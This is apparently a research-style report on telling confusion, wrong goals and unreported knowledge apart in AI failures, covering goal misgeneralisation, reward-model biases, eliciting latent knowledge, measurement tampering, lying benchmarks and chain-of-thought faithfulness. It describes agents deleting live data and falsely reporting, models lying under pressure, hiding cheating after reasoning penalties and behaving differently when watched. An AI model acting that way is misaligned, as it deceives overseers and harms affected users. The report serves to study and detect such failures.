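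Its developers responded by adding such positions to its training. In 2024, Tom Tseng, Euan McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training the program against them, and the other replaced the usual convolutional network with a different design. Some of the defences stopped known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with new variants of the same ring.

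These results show that a system trained by acting can reach superhuman skill and still make basic errors of understanding. They reveal less about how often such errors happen, because an attacker needed a great deal of computation to find the losing positions, and an ordinary opponent would rarely reach one. Whether such errors cause failures in use therefore depends partly on whether anyone has a reason to search for them. Unlike Go programs, language models can also read, use words to think through a puzzling position and ask questions, and the third premise relies on abilities like these.

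### Unfamiliar environments

ARC-AGI-3 tests some of those abilities more directly. It places an AI agent in small, game-like environments without instructions, so the agent has to experiment to learn what its moves do and what counts as success. People can solve all the environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released it in March 2026, it reported a best score of 0.50% among leading models. In September, the best model scored 62.7% on the foundation's Standard harness, the software it uses to run different models so that their scores are comparable. The same model scored 99.9% with memory-management features designed by its developer, so most of the remaining gap had little to do with being unable to work out the rules.

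A rise this fast is strong evidence that networks don't always fail in surroundings that differ from those they were trained in. It supports the third premise, at least for agents that can explore.

But an agent in ARC-AGI-3 has every reason to realise that it doesn't know the rules, whereas shortcuts cause harm when a situation looks familiar. The network that used hospital tokens had no sign that a new hospital's scans needed a different rule, and KataGo was playing on an ordinary board. The ARC-AGI-3 agent can also restart a game after making mistakes. This evidence suggests that capable systems are quickly getting better at learning in situations they recognise as new, where they get feedback and their mistakes have no lasting consequences. The tests provide much less evidence about how systems handle changes they don't notice or actions they can't undo.

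### Consistent and random errors

A model can also fail by being erratic, a possibility the argument leaves out when it treats a failure as either a misunderstanding or a bad aim. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of a model's error is erratic. They wanted to know whether more capable systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by taking actions that serve no goal.

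They ran the same model on the same question at least 30 times in most experiments. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answers vary from run to run. In the multiple-choice tests, the examples shown before the question also varied. The researchers then split the error into two parts:

$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how far single answers scatter around that average. The quantity of interest is the share of the error that comes from variance, summed over all questions $i$:

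$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variation in its answers to the same question. It is 0 if the model gives the same answers every time and 1 if its average answer is right and all its error comes from variation. Because it is a share, a model can make fewer errors and still have a higher error-incoherence.

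The tests included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, safety questions and repairs to real software. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 or earlier. In every setting, error-incoherence or a related measure of scatter rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions.

Long reasoning usually means a hard question, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence, although accuracy was about the same in both groups. However, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in most models.

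The results for model size were mixed. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger ones had less error-incoherence on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the results were noisy. The researchers also trained small networks of increasing size to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned to head for the right point before they became steady enough to reach it.

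Averaging several attempts reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This is practical when a model is answering questions, but not when an agent has already taken an action such as sending an email or deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues concluded that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a goal the AI was not trained to pursue. They thought this made it relatively more important to avoid rewarding the wrong thing in training, since a model could still pursue that consistently.

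### What the critics objected to

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticizes the measure, the account of the results and the conclusion about future systems. Its example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Almost all of this model's error is variance, but the error is tiny, and variance's share of it doesn't show whether the model could carry out a harmful plan. The abstract of the conference version of *The Hot Mess of AI* made this easy to miss by calling that share simply "incoherence", which suggests muddled thinking.

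Suppose a model picks the right option on a question with probability $a$ and otherwise always picks the same wrong one. With squared error, one of the versions the researchers tried, the error is $2(1-a)$ and the variance is $2a(1-a)$, so the error-incoherence is $a$. If the model is right nine times in ten, it scores 0.9, even though all its mistakes are identical. The score describes how much the model's answers change between runs, so a high score doesn't show that the mistakes themselves are senseless.

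Another objection was that the main finding is trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and mistakes are random. The same case counts against this, because lower accuracy there means lower error-incoherence, so error-incoherence does not automatically rise on harder questions. A better objection is that longer runs may give more varied answers because of the question, regardless of the model. A short chain of reasoning may be able to make only one answer to a question plausible, while a long chain can make several plausible.

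The dispute about model size is partly about which experiments to count. According to the critique, error-incoherence stayed level or fell in most experiments as models grew, and the paper's abstract emphasised the exceptions. One of the researchers replied that it rose in two of the three main comparisons. One of those two is a survey in which some people ranked animals, machines and organisations by intelligence and others ranked them by coherence, so it is weak evidence about neural networks. The experiments with language models don't establish a trend in either direction.

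The critique's most useful point for diagnosis is that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a tendency to pursue something else. The small networks that failed to find the lowest point had a large bias, but they weren't pursuing a different target. Shortcuts also produce bias. A network that labels every gull in a forest a landbird is perfectly consistent, so its error counts as bias, as do the errors of a system with a bad goal. Splitting error into bias and variance therefore can't distinguish confusion from a wrong aim.

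The paper may still bear on the argument about advanced systems. One of its defenders reasoned that if competence generalises well and aims do not, a capable model in a new situation should competently pursue the wrong thing, so its failures should be consistent. Scattered failures would be evidence against that picture. He thought the experiments provided extremely weak evidence against it, which seems about right. They tested models from 2025 on tasks with known answers, and they would not detect a model that behaved well during tests in order to misbehave later.

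One of the researchers agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The team revised the paper and its summary to use the term "error-incoherence". In the revised summary, Hägele and colleagues say their most robust finding is that variance dominates on long tasks, and they describe the relationship between error-incoherence and intelligence as inconsistent.

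### Drift in long tasks

*Capable but Unreliable* (2026), a later study, supports the finding about long tasks by another method. It compares repeated runs of the same tasks by agents from 11 families of leading models. Successful runs tend to use tools in a similar order, called the canonical path, regardless of the model. The study measures how closely each run follows this path. On tasks where a model always succeeded, its runs stayed close to the path and varied little. Variation was intermediate on tasks where the model always failed, because it kept taking the wrong path, and highest on tasks where it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed.

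The study attributes many of the mixed cases to drift, in which random choices gradually take the agent off a path it is able to follow. This explanation assumes that the randomness between runs is independent of anything else that affects success. If the assumption holds, some failures on long tasks that look like missing ability are due to unreliability, and better knowledge would not prevent them.

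The easiest way to investigate a failed run is to repeat the task many times from the same starting point. If the model succeeds in a fair share of the runs, it has the ability, and chance played a part in the failure. If it fails in the same way every time, chance is a poor explanation. The model may be relying on a shortcut, lack the concept, or be competently pursuing something its developers did not intend.

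## Three explanations of a harmful error: confusion, a wrong goal, unreported knowledge

Suppose a company asks a language-model agent to free up disk space by deleting old backups. The agent deletes a database that customers were using, then reports that it removed only backups. It does the same in every repeated run, so the error is unlikely to be chance.

The agent may have been confused. Perhaps the database's name ended in "old", and in the training data nobody needed files with names like that. If so, the agent believed it was deleting a backup, and its report was sincere.

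The agent may instead have had a wrong goal. If, in training, freeing more space always earned more reward and never did damage, it could have learned to free as much space as possible and to write whatever report gets the task marked complete. In that case, it recognised the database and deleted it anyway because it was the largest file.

The explanation may instead be unreported knowledge. The agent may have deleted the database by accident, for example by mistyping a path, and detected the loss when customers' requests began to fail. In that case, the model represented what had happened, but its report described what the company expected to read.

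These explanations can overlap. An agent can't be confused about a fact and know it at the same moment, but it can be confused about one fact and fail to report another, or learn the truth later and not report it. An agent with a wrong goal can also hold false beliefs, or can know the facts and leave them out of its report. Unreported knowledge explains only the false report, so engineers who find it still have to explain the deletion.

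### What would change the behaviour

The explanations differ in what they predict if the engineers change something:

| Change | Confusion | Wrong goal | Unreported knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that the database is live | The agent leaves it alone | The agent still deletes it, unless the evidence affects its own aim | The report stays false unless the reader can see the evidence too |
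| A more capable model | Usually fewer errors | The same aim, pursued more effectively | More knowledge that people can't check |
| More training of the same kind | Little change | Little change | Little change |
| Training on cases where the cue fails | Usually helps | Often helps | Helps only if someone can label those cases correctly |

If an engineer tells the agent that the database was live, a confused agent will correct its report, but so will an agent that writes whatever the engineer believes, because it has just learned what that is. The engineer can learn more by putting the evidence in a log that the agent will read and the engineer apparently won't. A confused agent should then correct its report, while an agent that writes what the engineer believes has no reason to.

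The prediction about capability is also only a tendency. KataGo, the Go program, was superhuman and still misjudged rings of stones.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of a network that learned a wrong goal from a correct reward. One demonstration used CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the experimenters moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

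Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralisation as a failure in which an agent earns little reward after a distribution shift because it still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward, $R' \neq R$. An agent that dies or gets stuck has a capability failure instead. They consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because an agent can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas incompetence only causes accidents.

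The agent's score alone can hide the problem, because a character that runs to the right will often hit the coin by accident. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and the baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's greater skill at staying alive. In one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin in view behind it.

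The cause is a spurious correlation between the coin and the end of the level, and training on exceptions to it helped. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level learned to collect them anywhere. A maze task needed more variation. The agent had to find cheese placed in a region around the top right corner, and it kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

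We could also describe the CoinRun agent as confused: it wants the coin and believes that coins are always at the end. The formal version of the definition doesn't settle this. It compares two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$, one in which an agent pursuing some reward produced it and one in which a "device" with no aim did. Goal misgeneralisation occurs if reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

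In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old position came from an agent, and about 0.07 for a path on which the policy got stuck. It therefore separates purposeful from aimless behaviour. But an agent that wants the goal and wrongly believes it hasn't moved would take the same path as one that wants to reach the old position.

Another experiment favours the wrong-goal explanation for CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. This fits a goal of moving right better than a belief that coins lie beside the wall, since an agent with that belief should have stopped there or turned back. Yet the critic, the part of the network that estimates future reward, gave its highest estimates beside the wall, whether or not a coin was visible. Two parts of one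 agent had learned different substitutes for the coin, and it isn't obvious which substitute should count as the agent's goal.

### Length and agreement

Developers train language models using scoring models called reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Ravuru and Srivastava could only list cues that these models might use, such as length and list formatting.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. They rewrote answers, exaggerating one feature at a time. Four reward models and three general language models acting as judges chose between the plain and exaggerated versions, and people judged 100 pairs for each feature. The models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, the features had a correlation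 of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with the choices of a reward model.

A strong preference for a feature is not always a shortcut. The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, and the models disagreed with them on only about 15% of those pairs. The models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon.

The likely source is a mild imbalance in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 examples, when only one of the two answers used jargon, people chose the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%.

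Correcting a model's reliance on one cue can create another problem. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) asked five reward models to choose between right and wrong answers to school maths problems. An older model favoured right answers when they were padded to almost three times the length. The developers of several newer models had curated the training data to remove this preference for length, but these models sometimes preferred a shorter wrong answer to a long right one. Fein and colleagues could reduce the length bias by removing a single direction from the network's activations, but the same method did not readily reduce the bias towards agreeing with the user. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reward models rely on several correlated cues at once, so suppressing one shifts the pressure of training onto the others.

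A reward model that uses length as a proxy for quality has learned an ordinary shortcut. The language model trained on its scores differs from the CoinRun agent because its long-winded answers earn the reward its developers gave, while running past the coin earns nothing. Langosco and colleagues call the language model's problem reward misspecification and distinguish it from goal misgeneralisation, which is the CoinRun agent's problem. An engineer can often tell the two apart by scoring the bad behaviour with the original reward. A high score means the reward needs fixing, and more varied training under the same reward won't help.

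A bias towards agreement is harder to fix than a bias towards length because people do reward agreement. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of people's preferences. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people preferred flattering answers about 50% of the time and reward models did so about as often, while language models acting as judges chose them 75–85% of the time. A reward model that learns to favour agreement may therefore accurately reflect the preferences of the people it learned from.

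### Whether a model knows its own goal

If engineers suspect a wrong goal, they can ask the model about it, but an honest answer may be wrong. If knowing its own goal means being able to predict its behaviour with confidence, a model may not know its goal. It may fail to anticipate the situations it will meet, or be unable to predict how it would act in one without being in it. Something it encounters in use may also change its later behaviour. A model that has been helpful in every short conversation could sincerely predict that it will remain helpful, then act very differently after several days of unsupervised work.

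A model may not realise the truth after its first bad act, because separate copies often share no memory of what the others did. Even a copy that remembers cheating on a test might not take this as a sign that it would do something much worse.

A model with so little self-knowledge could still do serious harm, since hacking and persuasion don't require skill at predicting one's own behavior. The model could even act strategically without being able to identify its goal. A person who might want children later can take steps now to keep the option open, and a model that assigns some probability to having a long-term goal has a similar reason to gather resources.

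*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), however, cites experiments in which language models showed some ability to report on their internal activations, recognise their own writing and express how uncertain they were. According to one quick guess, there is a 4.5% chance that people would understand a near-future model's wrong goal better than the model does. This figure comes from multiplying a 25% chance that the model is poor at introspection, a 30% chance that it has reflected little on its behaviour, and a 60% chance that people have studied its goals more than it has. All three inputs are guesses, and the result would be higher for weaker models. It would also be higher for a model that behaves like different characters in different settings, because the character answering the question may have no access to how another would act.

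A model's denial is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't have a wrong goal. Asking a model about its goals may also lead it to pursue one more consistently, if it becomes convinced that it has that goal.

### The diamond and the camera

The standard thought experiment about unreported knowledge comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). In it, an AI system operates the many locks and traps of a vault that holds a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. The system's main component is a predictor, a network that predicts what the camera will show next from its view so far and a proposed sequence of actions. The system searches through possible sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

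A sequence can look good because it keeps the diamond safe or because it interferes with the camera. In Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), for example, a thief tapes a photograph of the diamond over the lens. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft, it must somehow represent the theft and the photograph. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of getting an answer based on that information when the owner asks whether the diamond is still there.

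The obvious method is to add a reporter to the predictor, a second output that answers questions. People can't label the cases they don't understand, so they train the reporter on easy ones, where the video and the actions make it clear what happened. At least two reporters would do well on these:

- The direct translator reads off what the predictor represents and puts it into human terms.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and seeing the actions, and gives that as its answer.

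Christiano and colleagues point out that the two have identical training loss if the people labelling the videos make no mistakes. The two give different answers only when a person would be fooled, which is when the owner needs the truth.

### Human belief as a spurious cue

This is the structure of Waterbirds, with the diamond's true location as the core feature and the viewer's belief as the cue:

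| | Diamond in the vault | Diamond gone |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer believes it is there | Many training examples | Viewer fooled, so the label is wrong |
| Viewer believes it is gone | False alarm, so the label is wrong | Many training examples |

The difference lies in the labels. In Waterbirds, the label always matched the bird, so each waterbird on land pushed the network a little towards using the bird. In the vault, people write the labels, so the label always matches their belief. Let $z$ be the truth and $b$ the viewer's belief. If both reporters do their jobs perfectly, their shares of wrong answers in training are

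$$\text{error}_{\text{simulator}} = P(b \neq b) = 0 \qquad\qquad \text{error}_{\text{translator}} = P(z \neq b) \ge 0$$

The translator can at best do as well as a reporter that relies on the cue. Whenever a viewer is fooled and nobody notices, the mislabelled case pushes the reporter towards the cue. Methods that give exceptions extra weight, such as group DRO, would make this worse if they treated those cases as exceptions.

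Greater capability can also make this problem worse. Suppose that viewers were fooled in 50 of 10,000 training videos. A reporter whose answers are always true matches 99.5% of the labels. A weak model that tries to predict the viewers' beliefs might match only 97%, so training would favour the truthful reporter. A stronger model that predicts those beliefs correctly 99.9% of the time would match more labels than the truthful reporter, so training would favour the stronger model instead. Everyday shortcuts often offer less advantage as a network gets better at detecting the core feature. Here, the network also gets better at predicting the viewers' beliefs, which brings its answers closer to the labels.

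The system that chooses the actions adds to the danger. If the reporter gives the answer a viewer would believe, an action sequence that fools the viewer gets a good rating, and a more powerful search will find more such sequences.

### Attempts to separate the two reporters

The natural fix is to collect cases where the viewer is fooled but the label is still correct. Christiano and colleagues considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the result. Suppose the operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 in the camera's software and exploits number 9. An observer who checks only for numbers 12, 17 and 90 notices nothing. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the case wrong, so training should favour the translator.

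However, a more capable reporter could simulate a tireless observer who checks every weakness a person could think of. It would catch number 9 and fit all the training data, but it would fail if the vault's AI used a fact about transistors that no human knows. Better supervision changes where the two reporters start to give different answers, but it doesn't guarantee that training produces the translator.

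Another approach is to favour simpler reporters. The predictor has already computed where the diamond is, so reading this off might be simpler than simulating a person's reasoning. This is the best reason for optimism, and it resembles the cases in which simplicity bias favours the core feature. But if the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, finding "the diamond" among them could be harder than predicting what a viewer would believe. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* adds that a model might predict a person's mistaken belief before it has computed the true answer, and that a penalty on computing time would then also favour the reporter that simulates a person.

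These arguments don't show that real networks become human simulators. ARC looks for any coherent case in which a training method would fail, however unlikely, because it wants methods that still work on much stronger systems. It acknowledges that such cases might not arise in practice. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) argues that, given recent evidence, the gap between what models represent and what they report is an empirical matter, but such a gap alone doesn't show that a model is simulating its judges.

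In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the problem with causal influence diagrams, which are graphs of how an agent's choices, information and surroundings affect one another. They define goal misgeneralisation in the same framework, and say that a natural but undesirable way for a model to generalise from training in honesty is to give the answers people would judge true. On this view, some unreported knowledge results from a wrong goal, because the model learned to aim for convincing answers when its developers wanted true ones.

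Christiano and colleagues offer a standard that can be applied to actual failures. A model knew better if it understood the question, its answer was plainly wrong, and it knew the answer was wrong. The last condition is most likely to hold when the model correctly predicts the consequences of an event but denies that it happened. If the agent that deleted the database reports that it removed only backups, but also prepares a notice for customers who can't log in, it probably represents internally that it deleted the database.

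### Measurement tampering

ELK covers any straightforward question that can be answered from a model's latent knowledge. Measurement tampering is a narrower problem, which *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) defines as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of good results instead of achieving the outcome people wanted. For instance, the vault's owner might install a camera, a scale under the diamond and an alarm on the door, and the system might interfere with all three.

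When every measurement looks good, the question is always whether the good outcome happened or tampering produced the readings. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* makes this distinction between a diamond that remains in a vault and one that only appears to.

The benchmark's task is also more manageable than ELK in general. It has a trusted set of cases in which overseers understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, and a wider untrusted set in which tampering sometimes occurred but nobody knows in which cases. A detector has to use the trusted cases to find the tampered ones, which doesn't require translating everything the model knows into human terms.

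An AI can tamper with measurements without planning to deceive anyone. In the story of the thief, the vault's AI might learn to let thieves cover the lens because people gave good ratings to the resulting videos. A confused system could also disable a sensor it took to be faulty. The definition of tampering covers only what happened to the measurements, so engineers still have to find out why it happened.

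### A formula for deception and confusion

*Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) tries to define precisely the difference between two kinds of failure. It imagines two AI gardeners whose owners both want natural-looking gardens of native plants. Alpha has come to think of beauty as symmetry and bright colour, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons. Beta understands what its owner wants but aims to minimise its effort. It arranges native flowers when the owner visits and lets grass take over afterwards.

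Young calls Alpha's failure goal drift or confusion. The paper uses "confusion" to mean a mismatch of aims, so in this report's terms Alpha has a wrong goal. The paper has no separate category for an agent that has the right aim but a false belief about the facts.

The formulas use mutual information, $I(X;Y)$, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Let $H$ be the human's intended goal, $A$ the agent's actual goal, $B$ its behaviour, and $O$ whether anyone is observing it (1 if so, 0 if not). Goal drift means that the agent's goal carries little information about the intended one:

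$$I(H;A) \ll H(H)$$

where $H(H)$ is the total uncertainty, or entropy, of the human's goal. Deception means that the agent's behaviour carries much less information about its goal when someone is watching:

$$I(A;B \mid O=1) \ll I(A;B \mid O=0)$$

This criterion has serious problems when applied to a particular failure. Entropy measures variation, so if a single agent has one fixed goal, the entropy of $A$ is zero, and so are both sides of the second formula. The formulas can only describe a population of agents with different goals. The first formula also doesn't measure whether an agent's goal matches its owner's. Suppose half the owners want native plants and half want exotic ones, and every agent learns the opposite of what its owner wants. The owner's goal then determines the agent's, so $I(H;A)$ equals $H(H)$, the value Young gives for perfect alignment.

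Young acknowledges that the quantities are hard to measure in a language model because nobody can observe its goals directly. The paper proposes an experiment in a small grid world but doesn't run it. The agent would earn reward for ordinary items during evaluation and a higher reward for secret items during deployment, and a visible signal would show which phase it was in. Even if the agent switched between the two kinds of item as expected, it might simply have learned which rewards go with each signal, without trying to hide anything.

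We can use one part of the proposal. If the agent's goal stays fixed, we can measure how much its behaviour depends on being observed, $I(B;O)$, without knowing what the goal is. Suppose Beta's owner is there on half of all days, and Beta tends the native flowers on 95% of those days and on 20% of the others. Then $I(B;O)$ is about 0.48 bits. For Alpha, which plants tulips whether or not its owner is there, $I(B;O)$ is zero.

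A positive value is ambiguous, because tests usually differ from ordinary use in ways unrelated to being watched. A network that relies on a background will also behave differently if the test has different backgrounds. To rule this out, engineers would have to change only the signs of observation, just as they would edit only the cue in a picture. A value of zero doesn't rule out unreported knowledge either. A human simulator gives the answer a viewer would believe whether or not anyone is checking, so this measure would miss the failure in the vault.

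Young's discussion of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, has a similar limitation. A model may agree because training has made approval its real aim, or because it has a better answer but changes its behaviour when it is being evaluated. Existing demonstrations mostly recorded what models say under observation, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Cases between the categories

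Sometimes a model gives the right answer in one context but not in another. In an example from Astral Codex Ten, a language model is asked what happens if you break a mirror, and it answers that you get seven years of bad luck. Asked whether this is true, the same model might well reply that it is a superstition. The model has the correct information, but it may not be deliberately withholding it. A model trained to continue text will give the superstition after the first question and the correction after the second, because those are the likely continuations.

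This fits the definition of unreported knowledge, since the model can represent the truth but its first answer doesn't state it. However, the first question may never have activated that knowledge, even if nothing suppressed it. In that case, the model was confused for practical purposes while it answered, and a reminder containing no new facts, such as an instruction to distinguish folklore from fact, should fix the error. Engineers investigating an incident therefore need to know whether the information was active when the model acted, rather than whether the model could state it in some other context.

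A model can also reach a false belief through its own reasoning. Suppose the agent with the backups finds a log showing that customers wrote to the database that morning. In its chain of thought, it first notes that the database seems to be in use, but then writes that the entries probably come from an automatic backup job and treats this guess as settled. By the time it deletes the database, it may believe that the database is a backup, so its final report may be honest. The agent had enough evidence and at first drew the right conclusion, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the error.

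The direction of such mistakes can help identify the cause. If the agent's guesses stop it from deleting harmless files as often as they let it delete important ones, its reasoning is careless. If they nearly always remove an obstacle to finishing the task, a wrong goal may be producing the false beliefs. Correcting the agent about one database would then help little, because it would probably find another convenient explanation for the next.

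## Tests of whether the model knew

The easiest way to find out whether the agent knew that the database was live is to ask a copy of the model. The engineers open a fresh conversation, show the copy the same file names and logs, and ask whether customers are using the database. They leave out the order to free up disk space, so the copy has no task that a truthful answer would obstruct. If the answer is yes, the model could have worked out the truth from what the agent saw. If the answer is no, the agent was probably confused. Reading the agent's reasoning, rerunning the case with the missing fact supplied, and examining the network's activations all need more work or more access.

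### Asking in a neutral setting

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, turned this comparison into a measurement. Each of their 1,500 examples concerns a proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. A pressure prompt puts the model in a situation where a false statement would serve some purpose. Separate neutral prompts ask for the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no propositions two more questions check related details. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief $B$. With $S$ as the statement under pressure and $T$ as the truth, the benchmark scores two different failures:

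$$\text{lie: } S \neq B \qquad\qquad \text{inaccuracy: } B \neq T$$

An ordinary accuracy test doesn't distinguish an honest mistake from a lie. Suppose the true poverty rate was 11.4%. The test would mark a model wrong if it believed the rate was 8% and answered 8%, and also if it believed the rate was 11.4% and answered 4%, though only the second model would be lying.

The researchers tested 30 models, all from early 2025 or before. Grok 2 lied on 63.0% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Part of the negative correlation may come from the scoring, which counts an answer as a lie only if the model has a consistent belief. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers can count as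 lies.

Ren and colleagues also asked GPT-4o, outside the role it had been playing, whether its earlier statement was true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdict in 83.6% of cases. A language model reads the answers and produces these verdicts, which agreed with human labels on 86.4% of a sample of 150. That is good enough for comparing models. But about one verdict in seven differs from a person's, so someone should read the answers when judging a single incident.

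The facts in an incident usually come from files that the agent read. One of the benchmark's six categories is similar. As *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes it, the system prompt privately gives the model certain facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. The benchmark asks no neutral questions in this category because the facts are already in the prompt. An engineer should still ask neutral questions after an incident, since an agent can overlook or misread a line in a long log.

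A correct neutral answer can mislead because, as with the broken mirror, the question may bring up knowledge that played no part when the agent acted. Some models also hide what they know, so a false answer doesn't prove ignorance. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without saying it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt, but they recovered it both by questioning the model and by reading its internal activity. In a later experiment, reported in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they trained models to act on a fact and deny it. One model wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied knowing the user's sex when asked directly, so a test based on that question alone would have classed it as ignorant.

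The most effective method in that later experiment was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model continue. With the backup agent, the engineers might start the reply with "The customers who were using this database were". But that opening assumes that customers were using the database, and a confused model might continue fluently anyway, so the engineers should try the same opening on databases that were unused. In the experiments, the researchers also knew there was a secret to find because they had put it there, but after an incident nobody knows whether there is one.

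The comparison misses two other cases. The MASK benchmark counts only explicit falsehoods, so a report that leaves out the database would pass. A model like the human simulator in the diamond vault gives the same false answer with and without pressure, so the benchmark would record the answer as an honest mistake.

### Reading the chain of thought

If the agent wrote "customers are using this, but it is the largest file" before deleting the database, that note is almost enough on its own to show that it knew the database was in use. If it wrote "the name ends in 'old', so this is a backup", the engineers have weaker evidence that it mistook the database for a backup, because a model can act for one reason and write down another.

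In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's written reasoning can omit a shortcut that influenced its answer. They gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions and wrote plausible justifications that didn't mention the pattern. The answer's position was a shortcut, like the background in Waterbirds.

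Models trained to reason at length do somewhat better. In 2025, Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. So a model may have used a fact that its chain of thought doesn't mention.

The models could easily use those hints without writing anything down. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that took some working out, and the models then almost always showed their work. In an incident, a chain of thought is therefore most informative about behaviour that needs many steps. An agent that forged a log to hide the deletion probably had to plan it in writing, whereas one that misread a file name may have done so in a single step that left no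 trace in its chain of thought.

An engineer also needs to know whether anyone has trained the model on the content of its reasoning. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat on programming tasks. With enough of this training, the model went on cheating but stopped writing about it. Outside investigators may be unable to read the full reasoning because, as Ren and colleagues point out, some developers censor or withhold it.

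### Supplying the missing fact

The engineers can also change what the agent knows and rerun the task. They restore the original files and add a log entry showing that customers wrote to the database that morning. A confused agent should now leave the database alone. If the agent deletes it anyway, it was not acting on the false belief, unless it disbelieved the log.

One run in each condition isn't enough. If the agent originally deleted the database in half of its runs, five runs in a row without a deletion would happen by luck once in 32 attempts. If it originally did so in nine runs out of ten, that would happen once in 100,000 attempts. The engineers should also add an irrelevant log entry of the same length in some runs, in case any change to the files alters the agent's behavior.

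Suppose the agent still deletes the database in most runs. To check whether it disbelieved the new log, the engineers can show the log to a fresh copy of the agent and ask neutrally whether the database is in use. If the copy answers yes, disbelief is an unlikely explanation. If it answers that the log looks artificial or that the situation is probably a test, the replay hasn't yet made the agent aware that the database is in use. Agents in safety evaluations have good reason to be suspicious, so the added evidence should look like the rest of the environment and come from a source the agent already relies on.

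When a model changes course after being told a fact, it may be responding to something else in the message. "Careful, customers are using this" states a fact, but it also warns the model and suggests that someone is watching. Ren and colleagues found that a warning alone can change behaviour. When they added an instruction to be honest and truthful, with no new information about the subject, honesty rose by 12.2% in Llama-2-7B and 8.8% in Llama-2-13B, two older open models. If the backup agent stops after a general reminder to be careful, it did not lack the fact. The cleanest comparison therefore gives the fact without a warning in one condition and the warning without the fact in another.

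The engineers can also run the reverse replay, replacing the live database with a real backup of the same name and size. If the agent's actions and written reasons stay the same down to the details, whether the database was live probably didn't affect the original decision. If the agent now omits extra steps it took originally, such as clearing the access log, it had probably noticed that the original database was live. In 2026, Anthropic ran replay experiments on Claude Mythos 5 after the model had attacked real systems.

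### Probing the activations

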